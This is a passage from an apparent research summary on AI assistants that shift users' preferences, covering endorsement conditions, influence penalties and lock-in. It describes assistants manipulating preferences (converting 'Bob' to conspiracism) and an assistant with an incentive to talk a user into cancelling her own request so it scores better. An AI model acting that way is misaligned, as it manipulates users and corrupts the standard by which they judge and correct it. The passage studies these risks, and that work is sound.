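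Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should be treated as a control problem over the path that preferences take. In the notation used here, the assistant's actions and the interface design steer both s and θ. The designer places conditions on the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … instead of maximizing the reward for any one of them. The path should stay coherent, rest on sound information, be free of manipulation, and leave the person more capable. She should also endorse it on reflection, which gives her a say in how she changes.

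Endorsement is the hardest of these conditions to apply, because conspiracist Bob would endorse his conversion but natural Bob would have refused it. Requiring approval from both is close to ParetoUD, so it would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. Another option is to let Bob rate the change itself as well as what the assistant shows him. Carroll and colleagues think such preferences about one's own preferences would be a useful addition to their model. They also warn against letting each version of him choose its numbers freely. Natural Bob could raise his penalty until conversion was no longer worthwhile, conspiracist Bob could raise his reward in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

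One reason to penalize influence is that an assistant that can change people's preferences can change the standard by which they judge it. An earlier paper on recommender systems, by Carroll and others, proposed estimating the preference shifts a system would cause and penalizing them. Companies can also profit from some changes in their users. Carroll and colleagues regard this as a further reason for concern, since their own examples go wrong even when the designer cares only about the user. But a general penalty would severely restrict the assistant. In most of their examples, an assistant that may not alter how preferences evolve can do nothing.

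Wrongly blocking a change to a person is easier to correct than wrongly making one. If a penalty blocks a change that would have been good for her, she hasn't changed and can still ask for it, but if the assistant makes a bad change, she may no longer object. This is a reason to penalize influence that nobody requested and to allow influence that the person asked for beforehand, as a student does when she signs up for a course.

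Alice asked her assistant beforehand to refuse her fast food. Holding her to that request forever would be lock-in. Letting her cancel it at any time avoids lock-in, but then an assistant that scores better when she is content has an incentive to talk her into canceling.
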